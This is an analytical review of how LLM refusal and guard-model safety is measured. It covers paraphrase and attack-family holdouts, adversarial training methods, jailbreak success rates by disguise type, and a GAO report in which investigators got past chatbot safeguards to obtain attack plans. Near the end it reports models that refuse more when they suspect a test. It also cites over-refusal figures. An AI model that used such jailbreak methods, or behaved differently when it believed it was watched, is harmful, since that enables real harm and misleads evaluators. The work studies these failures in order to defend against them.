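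Three experts rated a sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety for 90 answers and on practicality for 94. Golchin and Wetter note that this exceeds the average agreement between two experts, which was 82% for safety and 77.33% for practicality. The comparison favors the judge, because a majority verdict is usually less erratic than one person's. The averages imply that the experts split two to one on the safety of 27 answers and the practicality of 34. By contrast, for every list, the judge rated an average of at least 98% of the unsafe answers as practical.

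Most of the ratings fell into one category, so a judge that always chose that category might have agreed with the experts almost as often. What matters here is the share a of harmless answers that the judge counted as successes. If the judge missed no harmful answers, solving the earlier formula for judging errors gives the true success rate p from the measured rate m:

p = (m − a)/(1 − a).

Any harmful answers the judge missed would only make the true rate higher. If the experts considered just 15 of the 100 answers safe, and all ten of the judge's disagreements with them were among those 15, then the judge wrongly marked two thirds of the safe answers as harmful (a = 2/3), and AdvBench's 87.54% falls to about 63%. Even under this deliberately unfavorable assumption, the reworded requests got harmful help about 16 times as often as the originals, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain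 the result.

### When a new wording deserves a different answer

The experts rated the answers rather than the reworded requests, so their ratings don't show whether a reader could have recognized what the requests were for. Intent belongs to the person who sends a prompt, and two people can send the same text for different reasons. Golchin and Wetter write of preserving "malicious intent", but they know the intent behind a reworded request because they started from the original, while the model receives only the text.

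Let P be the probability that someone who sends a given prompt means harm, H the damage done by helping such a person, and B the benefit of helping anyone else. A simple rule is to refuse when

P × H > (1 − P) × B.

If H is ten times B, the rule is to refuse whenever P is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose 90% of the people who send a blunt request mean harm, but only 5% of those who send a milder version do. A model that applied the rule perfectly would refuse the blunt request and answer the milder one. On a paraphrase holdout, this would count as a failure to generalize, even though the model had memorized nothing.

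The rule gives a different result for the gravest harms. If H is a thousand times B, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the model should refuse both versions. So paraphrase tests are more informative about help with weapons of mass destruction than about most of AdvBench, which covers many subjects people also ask about for ordinary reasons. Artificial Analysis's safety index, launched in December 2026, avoids much of this ambiguity because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

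It isn't clear how far this excuses the ten models. The rewordings were supposed to keep every relevant detail, so a careful reader might have guessed the purpose of many of them. To find out, researchers could show the reworded requests to people who haven't seen the originals and ask what each one is for. If most readers recognize the harmful purpose, the models should have recognized it too.

### A recount of the guard-model results

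Guard models did worse on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that contamination may explain the lower scores but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts are also framed more subtly, and the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts, which matters because accuracy includes letting harmless prompts through.

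The paper's table of sources lists 610 harmless prompts but gives the total as 510, and the sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. A later table of errors by category does fit the stated totals. It implies that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never blocked anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a "generalization gap" of 31 points.

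Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts separately, with both sets combined. Since only ten harmless prompts were new, these figures give a narrow range for the number of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The ranges below cover every possible score on those ten. Young's table of gaps omits one of the ten guards.

| Guard model | Reported drop in accuracy, in points | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
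|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

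LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. This guard catches about a fifth of them whether they are public or new, and it scored better on the public set only because it lets nearly all harmless prompts through. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's drop probably has the same cause. But Qwen3Guard still falls from about 90% to roughly a third, and four other guards also drop considerably.

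Some of the new prompts labeled as harmful don't look harmful. One example in the paper asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another asks to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators, but annotators can agree on a label that is too strict. Still, mislabeling alone can't plausibly explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The guard flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 prompts. If those were 90% of the truly harmful prompts, more than 80 of the 135 would have to be harmless.

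Two possible explanations remain: contamination and subtler framing. Averaged over all the guards, between 8% and 24% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests got through, depending on the category, compared with about 45% of the attack strings from two public collections. Many of those strings had been public since 2022 or 2023, so publication alone didn't make a prompt easy to catch. JailbreakBench's requests are easier to catch, most likely because they are so blunt, and the new prompts are the least blunt of all.

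Contamination is a more serious possibility for Qwen3Guard. JailbreakBench supplied only 100 of the 800 harmful public prompts, so this guard must have caught at least 88% of the attack strings, far more than the average guard. It may have trained on those strings, or it may be good at spotting elaborate attacks and bad at spotting polite questions with a harmful purpose.

Young also tested five of the guards with seven instruction formats. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm. But the test prompts stayed the same, so a guard that had memorized them would also pass this test.

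A small gap doesn't by itself show that a guard is good, because a guard that decided by coin flip would catch half the harmful prompts in each set and have no gap. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. Granite-Guardian caught more of the new prompts, but it also failed to pass about 34% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

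### Which changes matter most

Testing models on the same requests in several forms can show which changes have the largest effect. The data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics did this with 38 models and 313 high-risk questions about science and technology (沈, 2026, *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*).

| Form of the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct | 7.6% |
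| Emotional appeal with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| Added prefix | 43.4% |
| Invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Invented scenario with examples | 53.8% |

The choice of disguise mattered much more than adding examples, which raised the success rate by 2.5 points for invented scenarios and lowered it by 4.2 points for emotional appeals. Making more changes to a prompt therefore doesn't reliably make the test harder. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. When the prompts combined an invented scenario with examples, 21 of the 38 models refused fewer than half of the requests.

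The evaluation also checked the answers for accuracy against scientific papers and encyclopedia entries. About 80% were fairly reliable, and 55% were both highly reliable and at high risk of misuse. Nearly half were therefore less useful to an attacker than the success rate alone might suggest. Golchin and Wetter's judge, which had no such reference material, rated nearly every unsafe answer as practical.

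These are disguises more than paraphrases, since an invented scenario changes what the model seems to be doing for the user. The literary and scholarly styles that Galisai and colleagues tested do this too, and they also raised success rates sharply. Replacing individual words has had much smaller effects. The studies used different models and judges, so their exact figures aren't comparable, but together they suggest that models respond more to a prompt's apparent purpose than to its vocabulary. If so, many of the failures on reworded prompts are failures to detect disguised requests rather than signs of memorization, though they are no less dangerous.

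### Tests by the US Government Accountability Office

*Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. On each platform, investigators sought help with planning a violent attack. Each time, the safeguards refused the request, removed text or suspended the account. The investigators then got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

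Unlike most studies of refusals, this one checked fairly carefully whether the answers would have helped. The investigators assessed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found them viable. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms assembled it in hours, while the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

The tests can't be used to rank the four companies, because the investigators sought information about explosives on two platforms and about attacks on the electrical grid on the other two. Like other adaptive tests, they also don't show why the safeguards failed. But common techniques were enough to get past the safeguards, so these platforms were not fully protected even against known kinds of attack, which developers have had plenty of opportunity to train against.

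### Private test sets

Evaluators can also keep new prompts private, as Maple and colleagues do. Capability testing has moved a long way in this direction. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of its main capability index, a majority for the first time.

Keeping the answers secret doesn't help when testing refusals, because everyone already knows the desired response to a harmful request. A mathematics benchmark can publish its questions and withhold the solutions, since a developer would still have to solve the problems before training on them. A refusal benchmark has to keep its prompts secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are really harmful or how closely they resemble published ones.

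Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but printed some example prompts. Without those examples, readers would have had no reason to suspect that some of the "harmful" prompts were harmless. Withheld details have long made safety tests hard to check. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that the wider research community couldn't corroborate the pre-release tests that outside groups ran for OpenAI and Anthropic. They also noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

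Gray Swan keeps the prompts in its hazard tracker private but publishes every result by model. It finds attacks through public competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 round, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attacks from competitions are realistic but not entirely secret, since the contestants who wrote them know them. Testing a hosted model also sends the prompts to its developer's servers, so keeping them private depends partly on the developer.

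The company also has commercial ties to the developers it tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them a steady supply of attack findings for guardrail design and safety training, and evaluations to cite when they release a model. The tracker has an independence policy, and nothing suggests that test prompts reach customers. But a customer could train on attacks much like those in the private tests, and outsiders can't measure how similar they are. Semantic duplicates can raise scores even when no prompt is copied.

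Private prompts can still be harder for some models than for others. Scale Labs, which has people write attack prompts for a leaderboard, acknowledges that writers who know particular models well may tailor attacks to those models' weaknesses. To limit this, it had the writers practice on three commercial models outside the leaderboard and left the 212 practice prompts out of the test, though the influence of writers' earlier experience with popular chatbots is harder to exclude.

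Private tests can also differ in which part of a product they measure. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. An attacker would encounter the models in the same way, but a closed model's score may include the effect of a guard model.

The company's safety index mixes public tests with an in-house one. A lower score on the in-house test could mean that a model has trained on the public ones, but it could also mean that the in-house test is harder, since it applies common attack techniques. Lower scores on Young's new prompts have the same two possible explanations. A private set would be better evidence of such training if it matched a public one in subject, bluntness and share of harmless prompts, much as the private mirror of GSM8K matched the original problems.

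## Whether adversarial training carries over to new attack families

A private or reworded prompt can still use an attack method that the developer has trained against. Evaluators need a family holdout to find out whether a defense stops unfamiliar methods. Most of the available results from such tests concern adversarial training.

### Attacks on text and on activations

In adversarial training, an attacker, usually a program or another model, looks for changes that make the current model comply with harmful requests. The developer then trains the model to refuse in those cases. The old attacks mostly stop working, so the attacker searches again and the cycle repeats. According to Mazeika and colleagues, an earlier attempt that used a fixed list of prompts instead of repeating the search had disappointing results.

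The attacker can change either the text of the prompt or the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the goal for activations roughly as

max over θ of the average of [ min over δ of z(H + δ) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, H is its activations on a harmful request, δ is a change chosen from an allowed set, and z measures how strongly the model favors refusal over compliance. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it.

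A search over text tends to find more attacks of the type it was built to find. Adversarial training on the model's activations might generalize better, because a prompt can affect the answer only through them. If the allowed changes to the activations include the effect of an attack that nobody has written yet, training against the worst change should protect against that attack too. But an unusual prompt may shift the activations far outside the allowed set, and the search for the worst change within that set may miss it.

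### R2D2 and its single training attack

Researchers saw this problem earlier in image classifiers. A classifier trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel often remained vulnerable to other changes, such as a small rotation or a large change to a few pixels.

R2D2, the language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for *HarmBench*, is a similar case. The team trained it against one attack, which optimizes a string of text against the model. Producing a string from scratch takes about 20 minutes on a model of this size, so the team reused a pool of strings, improving eight at a time and replacing a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep it varied. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests for R2D2 and for Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without attacks.

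| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| Optimized string used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Six other string-optimizing attacks | 60.5–62.8% | 0–5.5% |
| Community templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Tree search | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The protection carried over almost completely to other attacks that optimize strings, but hardly at all to tree search. Community templates also succeeded much less often, but they did no better than plain requests on either model. R2D2 had learned to refuse plain requests, which could alone explain the drop, so the drop may not show transfer to a different family.

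The contrast is sharpest on the 200 standard requests, which come without a background document and don't ask for copyrighted text. Plain requests and tree search both succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr, but on R2D2 plain requests succeeded 1% of the time and tree search 76.5%. R2D2 had learned to refuse these requests when someone asked plainly, but this protected it very little when another model reworded them. Its failure on past-tense requests fits this pattern.

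R2D2's protection also depended on the type of request. The attack used in training never succeeded on the standard requests, but it succeeded on 21% of requests that came with a background document. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train on several different attacks for robustness to generalize.

### Removing the refusal signal during training

Yu and colleagues tried a much cheaper way to attack activations. Earlier research had found that models often rely on a single direction in their activations when they refuse. This direction, the refusal feature, is

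r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

For a random share of the harmful requests in training, the researchers delete this component from the activations h,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and train the model to refuse anyway. With its usual signal gone, the model has to find other evidence that the request is harmful. The researchers recompute r every four steps, since training keeps changing the model. All this takes about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary refusal training, compared with more than 2,500 times as many for R2D2's method.

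The table shows results for Mistral 7B, a model with fairly weak safety training. Every method used refusals of harmful requests. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless but suspicious-looking XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Optimized strings | Prompts refined by another model | Evolved prompts | Community templates | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
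| None added | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusals only | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2's method | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Changes to the input embeddings | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| Refusal feature removed | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Ordinary refusal training is the right baseline, and it alone made most community templates fail. On prompts refined by another model, R2D2's method did only 4 points better than this baseline. With 400 test requests, that difference could be due to chance. Removing the refusal feature during training halved the success rate of these prompts and caused no more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training.

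Training a model against changes to its internal numbers doesn't always protect it from refined prompts. The fourth method in the table, which changes the embeddings (the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer), gave no extra protection. On Llama 3 8B, 20.7% of refined prompts succeeded against a model trained against changes to its middle layers, about the same as the 19.4% with R2D2's method. Training with the refusal feature removed lowered the rate to 11.5%. However, the researchers used a ready-made middle-layer model, so its training data may explain some of the difference.

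Refusal-feature training used no text attacks, so all four attacks in the table were held out. But Yu and colleagues had studied the same four while designing the method, so the test is less independent than it looks. Some optimized strings still worked on the trained Llama model, often by getting it to answer in slang or in a language other than English. The researchers computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

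### A model that invents attacks

A developer can have a model invent many attacks instead of choosing one. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, gave a reasoning model strategies drawn from ten research papers. The model then analyzed its failed attacks and generated new strategies. After each of two rounds, the team trained a defender model to refuse the attacks that had worked. The defender had earlier training that disrupts its internal processing of harmful requests.

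The team held out five published attacks, and their average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85%. Three of the five had never worked on the starting model, and a fourth had worked only 3.75% of the time. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from one attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% after one round and 38% after two.

Even that result is uncertain, because the 100% comes from a rule-based judge. A language-model judge rated the starting model as already resisting most of these attacks, so the training may have changed how the model declined more than whether it gave harmful help.

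Wang and colleagues also tested the defender on strategies that the attacker invented for 100 new requests, with eight attempts each. The attacks succeeded on 73% of requests against the starting model and on 4% after the first round of training. After the attacker practiced against the new defender, it succeeded on 9%. This is good protection, but mostly against a single attacker whose earlier strategies were in the training data.

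The same strategies are a harder test for the ready-made model trained against changes to its middle layers, which had never trained on them. The five published attacks had an average success rate of 2.25% against this model, lower than against any of Wang and colleagues' defenders. But the attacker, which had practiced only on other models, succeeded on 39% of requests at the start and 60% by the end, so training on activations had not made the model generally robust. The 60% may overstate the danger, since some of the example prompts in the paper ask only for general facts that a model could reasonably give.

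### Training on fifteen plain requests

The most direct family-holdout experiment is also one of the most recent. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave a model's parameters unchanged and adjust the outputs of a fifth of its attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words to draw on. A small controller multiplies each chosen head's output by

α = exp(log 5 · tanh(u)),

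where u depends on what the head is processing at that moment. The factor α always lies between 1/5 and 5, so the controller can weaken or strengthen a head but not reverse its effect. Training picks the heads and sets the controller together, using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

The researchers trained the main version on five examples each of plain harmful requests, attacks written by people, and optimized strings. They then repeated the training with all 15 harmful examples taken from a single group, and tested every version on nine kinds of prompt. The version trained only on plain requests had an average rejection rate of 96.44%, compared with 96.58% for the version trained on the mixture.

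Six of the nine kinds of attack are optimized strings, so those averages weight them heavily. The next table groups the attacks and averages the results over the five models tested.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks written by people | Prompts refined by another model | Six kinds of optimized string | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defense) | 57% | 49% | 74% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 94% | 94% | 97% | 10.3% |
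| Attacks written by people | 99% | 98% | 98% | 11.1% |
| Optimized strings | 94% | 92% | 98% | 11.4% |
| All three | 89% | 92% | 98% | 10.1% |

Training on optimized strings helped against refined prompts, a transfer that R2D2 mostly lacked. Training on plain requests worked about as well, so the training data didn't need to include any attacks. The mixture did worst on attacks written by people, although a third of its harmful examples were of that kind. Most of the shortfall came from two models. With so few examples, the result may depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

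Small differences in the table mean little. The guard model used as the judge disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of answers to harmful prompts, and many of the gaps between rows are no larger than that.

### Whether the families were new to the models

Even if the defense's training data leaves out an attack family, the underlying model may have been trained on it. Without any defense, the five models rejected between 43% and 87% of the harmful prompts. The automated attacks were all public by the end of 2023, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 came out later, so their developers could have trained them on these attacks.

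Prior exposure probably doesn't explain the whole result. The other three models came out in the second half of 2023, when several of the attacks were at most a few months old. Their average rejection rate still rose from 61% to 95% after training on plain requests alone.

However, all five models had already learned to refuse most plain harmful requests. Fifteen examples can't teach a model what counts as harmful across nine kinds of prompt, and Obidov and colleagues based the refusals they trained each model to give on that model's own refusals. The controller must therefore mostly be strengthening an existing tendency to refuse. The experiment shows that this tendency can extend to attacks that used to succeed, but not that a model without safety training would acquire it from 15 examples.

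Some of the gain may also come simply from changing the model, because an attack optimized against one version can fail on a slightly different one. When the researchers optimized two attacks against the defended models, the average rejection rate was 85%, compared with about 95% when the same attacks were optimized against the undefended models. On DeepSeek's model, the defense had raised rejection of one kind of optimized string from 58% to 93%, but newly optimized strings reduced it to 71%.

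*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) takes the idea of training without attacks further. Its method starts from the activations of harmful requests that a model refuses and searches for directions that would turn refusal into compliance. It then trains a separate mechanism to push activations shifted in these directions back toward refusal while leaving those of harmless requests alone. All six attack families in the test were held out, and most attack success rates on three models were below 5%. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the range that real attacks produce, which helps explain why the defense carried over. However, the paper calls these families classical, so here too the models' earlier training may have included them.

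### Do different attacks work in the same way?

If very different attacks switch off the same internal signal, a defense that protects this signal should work against all of them. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of attack all moved a model's activations in a direction roughly opposite to the refusal feature. When they reset the feature to the value it usually has on harmful requests, nearly all the attacks that had worked stopped working.

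In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested more kinds of attack. For each kind, they averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without the attack. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations on prompts that had succeeded, most of which used other kinds of attack. The table shows how many still succeeded.

| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | With the harmfulness component removed from the vector | After subtracting a random vector |
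|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one kind of attack stopped nearly all the other kinds, even when the two were as different as an invented persona and a string of gibberish. In three of the models, removing the component that separates harmful from harmless requests took away much of the vector's effect. These attacks therefore seem to work largely by making a request register as less harmful.

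This evidence is weaker than it looks as a prediction of transfer. An attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse, so if one signal controls refusal, every successful attack must leave that signal low. One attack may suppress the signal directly, while another may make a harmful request look harmless. Protecting the signal from suppression helps only against the first. Subtracting a jailbreak vector also pushes the model toward seeing harm. Ball and colleagues found that a push in the harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless questions as well, and a defense that made a model refuse everything would also stop every kind of attack.

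Several results don't fit a single mechanism. On MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component made almost no difference, so the attacks on that model must share something else. The attacks that lowered perceived harmfulness most weren't the most successful, and one persona attack lowered it relatively little but worked about 96% of the time on Qwen. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognize the harm and still prioritize following instructions, much as OpenAI's early reasoning models did with past-tense requests.

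The study also left out attacks that use certain encodings and attacks spread over several messages. Encoded requests may be the most likely to work differently, because a model that can't read a request early enough produces no refusal signal for the attack to suppress. Training that protects the signal should carry over to attacks that leave the harmful request recognizable, but less well to attacks that hide it. The refusal-feature model's failures in other languages are consistent with this.

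### What transfer seems to depend on

Training on more varied attacks probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. R2D2 was trained against a single attack and was protected mainly against similar ones. In the Rapid Response experiments, training a guard model on varied imitations of attacks improved it considerably. Wang and colleagues used many strategies in their first round of training, yet it barely changed results on the one held-out attack with much room to improve. In AttentionSwitch, training on 15 attacks written by people worked better than training on a mixture of three groups. Variety may help only when there are enough examples of each kind of attack, and no experiment here changes the number of families while keeping the number of examples per family fixed.

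The level at which training acts also matters, but going deeper into the model doesn't always help. The methods that carried over best on published attacks acted on components closely tied to refusal. Removing the refusal feature during training worked better than searching more broadly over embeddings or activations, at least against refined prompts. Obidov and colleagues found that adjusting a fifth of the attention heads led the model to reject 96.6% of attacks, compared with 92.3% when they adjusted all of them.

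Any transfer figure also depends on how much over-refusal the developer accepts. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned each entire model on the same 30 prompts, the models refused 96.1% of harmful prompts, nearly the same rate as with AttentionSwitch. But they also refused about 82% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and four of the five models scored no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge.

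Over-refusal increased much less with AttentionSwitch. With 120 training prompts instead of 30, its rejection rate rose from 96.6% to 99.1% and its over-refusal rate from 10.1% to 13.0%. These over-refusal figures are fairly trustworthy because the harmless training prompts came from a different dataset than the test prompts. By contrast, Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest prompts and tested on 100 others from the same set, so their models may refuse more often when harmless prompts look suspicious in some other way.

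## A test design that separates the explanations

A model may fail on reworded attacks because it memorized the old wording, because the new wording hides the harm better, or because the judge made more errors. An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations with a single holdout, but can rule out several by putting the same harmful requests through every kind of test.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 harmful requests and prepares four versions of each:

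- the request inside a published attack string
- the same prompt with both the string and the request reworded
- the original request inside a newer attack from the same family
- the original request inside an attack from a family that the developer left out of training

Each request also needs a harmless twin, which uses much of the same vocabulary for a legitimate purpose. If the harmful request is for help forging prescriptions, the twin might ask how pharmacists spot forged ones. The evaluator sends the twin both on its own and inside the published attack string, for a total of 600 prompts.

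The harmless twin needs to contain the attack string too. FORTRESS, a public safety benchmark, has harmless counterparts to its harmful requests, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) describes the harmful requests as adversarial in style and the harmless ones as ordinary. A model that refused requests based only on their adversarial style would therefore score perfectly on both sets.

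### Expected results for five defenses

The five defenses below differ in what triggers a refusal. A string list blocks published attack strings. A cue detector refuses prompts that contain words common in harmful requests. A family-level detector refuses anything that looks like role-play, which is the published attack family in this example. A request-based defense refuses when the user wants something harmful. The fifth defense refuses nearly everything.

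Without a defense, each attack succeeds on 60% of requests and the model refuses 2% of harmless prompts. For simplicity, 2% of attacks succeed against a defense that recognizes them, except that the string list catches every listed string. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates, and the last two show refusal rates for harmless twins.

| Defense | Published wording | Reworded | Newer, same family | Left-out family | Twin in published string | Twin asked plainly |
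|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String list | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 2% |
| Cue detector | 2% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Family-level detector | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 98% | 2% |
| Request-based defense | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Refuses nearly everything | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |

The published wording, which most benchmarks use, separates none of the five. The next table gives a comparison that separates each pair.

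| | Cue detector | Family-level detector | Request-based defense | Refuses nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String list | Newer attacks | Reworded attacks | Reworded attacks | Reworded attacks |
| Cue detector | | Left-out family | Reworded attacks | Reworded attacks |
| Family-level detector | | | Left-out family, or twin in published string | Left-out family |
| Request-based defense | | | | Either twin |

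The rows for the cue detector and the model that refuses nearly everything differ only on reworded attacks, and only if the rewording removes the cue. Adding a few everyday prompts without the suspicious vocabulary would distinguish the two models, because the cue detector would answer those prompts.

If the developer trained on the family that was meant to be left out, a family-level detector scores 2% there and looks like a request-based defense. The twin inside the published string still distinguishes the two without any knowledge of the training data. But a developer can also train a family-level detector to allow harmless role-play, as Sangfor did with its guard model, and then only a family that is new to the detector will expose it.

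The left-out family should also leave the request readable, or a request-based defense may fail simply because it can't decode the text.

Real products combine several defenses, so their results will fall between these rows. A 30% success rate on reworded attacks could mean that the defense stops half the attempts on every request or every attempt on half the requests. Repeating each prompt and checking the results for each request would show which it is. The second pattern would suggest that the defense covers only some subjects.

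### The crossed comparison

Newer attacks may succeed more often because the model has memorized the old ones or because the new ones are better attacks. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can rewrite both sets in the same way and measure the gap in success rate between old and new attacks before and after rewriting. Rewriting the newer attacks adds another 100 prompts.

If the model refused the old attacks because it recognized their wording, rewriting should make them succeed more often and shrink the gap. If the new attacks are simply harder to resist, the gap should persist after rewriting. The success rates below are invented, and all three cases start from the same 30-point gap.

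| Case | Old, original | New, original | Old, rewritten | New, rewritten | Gap after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognized the old wording | 5% | 35% | 28% | 36% | 8 points |
| New attacks are harder | 5% | 35% | 6% | 34% | 28 points |
| Rewriting broke the attacks | 5% | 35% | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

When the rewriting breaks the attacks, the gap shrinks even more than when the model recognized the old wording, even though those results are not evidence of recognition. The evaluator therefore has to check which success rate changed. A rise for the old attacks suggests recognition, while a fall for the new ones means the rewriting damaged them. Running the same prompts on a model without the defense would confirm the damage.

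Zhang and colleagues, who made this kind of comparison with LiveCodeBench, advise evaluators to report how much a score changes when a problem's wording changes but its core does not, instead of a single score.

A persistent gap doesn't rule out familiarity with the old attacks, because the developer may have trained the model on many rewordings of them. A control model helps because attacks that are inherently harder to resist should succeed more often against it too.

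Rewriting can also soften the requests. If it softened old and new requests equally, the effect would partly cancel out in the crossed comparison, but not if the old ones were blunter to begin with. The safest approach is to use the same 100 requests in both sets and rewrite each only once, so that old and new attacks contain identically worded requests.

### Paired tests and clustered prompts

Every condition uses the same requests, so the evaluator can compare each request's results across conditions, which is usually more precise than comparing two averages. Suppose attacks succeed on 10 of 100 requests in the published wording and on 18 when reworded. If the two results came from separate samples of requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point rise would run from about −2 to 18 points, which includes zero.

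Now suppose the results show that 8 requests succeeded in both wordings, 10 only when reworded and 2 only in the published wording. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(10 + 2 − (10 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.034,

and the interval narrows to about 1 to 15 points. McNemar's test uses only the 12 requests whose result changed. It asks how often a fair coin would split 12 tosses at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, and the answer is about 4% of the time.

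Paraphrases need the opposite correction because, like AdvBench's near-duplicates, they make a test look larger than it is. For n requests with m paraphrases each, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information about the average success rate is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results for paraphrases of the same request. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 100 requests, ten paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1,000/5.5, or about 182.

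At a success rate of 30%, treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, when it should be 3.4. Writing more paraphrases of the same 100 requests hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give only the precision of 200 independent prompts. Dividing the 1,000 prompts into 200 requests with five paraphrases each would give the precision of about 333.

Attack strings also create clusters, and these can reduce the effective sample size even more. If the evaluator puts all 100 requests into each of ten new attack strings, and results that share a string have a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. For the newer attacks and the left-out family, the number of different strings may therefore matter more than the number of requests.

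A cluster bootstrap, which Zhang and Stadie used for their forecasting comparisons, accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related items and recalculating the result. In a refusal test, the evaluator would resample both requests and attack strings.

The crossed comparison needs the most data because it combines four success rates. In the case where the model recognized the old wording, rewriting reduced the gap by 22 points. With 100 requests per condition, treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is about 6 to 38 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take about 270 requests per condition, though pairing should lower this somewhat.

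### Refusing because it looks like a test

Another explanation, which would undermine the whole design, is that a model refuses because it recognizes a safety test. If it recognized only famous prompts as tests, it would refuse those and comply with the rest, much as if it had memorized them. If it recognized all 600 prompts as tests, it could refuse every harmful request and answer every twin, giving the same results as a request-based defense even if it complied with the same harmful requests in ordinary use.

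Reasoning models sometimes write that they may be in a test, and they can refuse more often when they do. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, 500 times on each of the 55 FORTRESS prompts that had drawn the most remarks of this kind. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing whether it would refuse.

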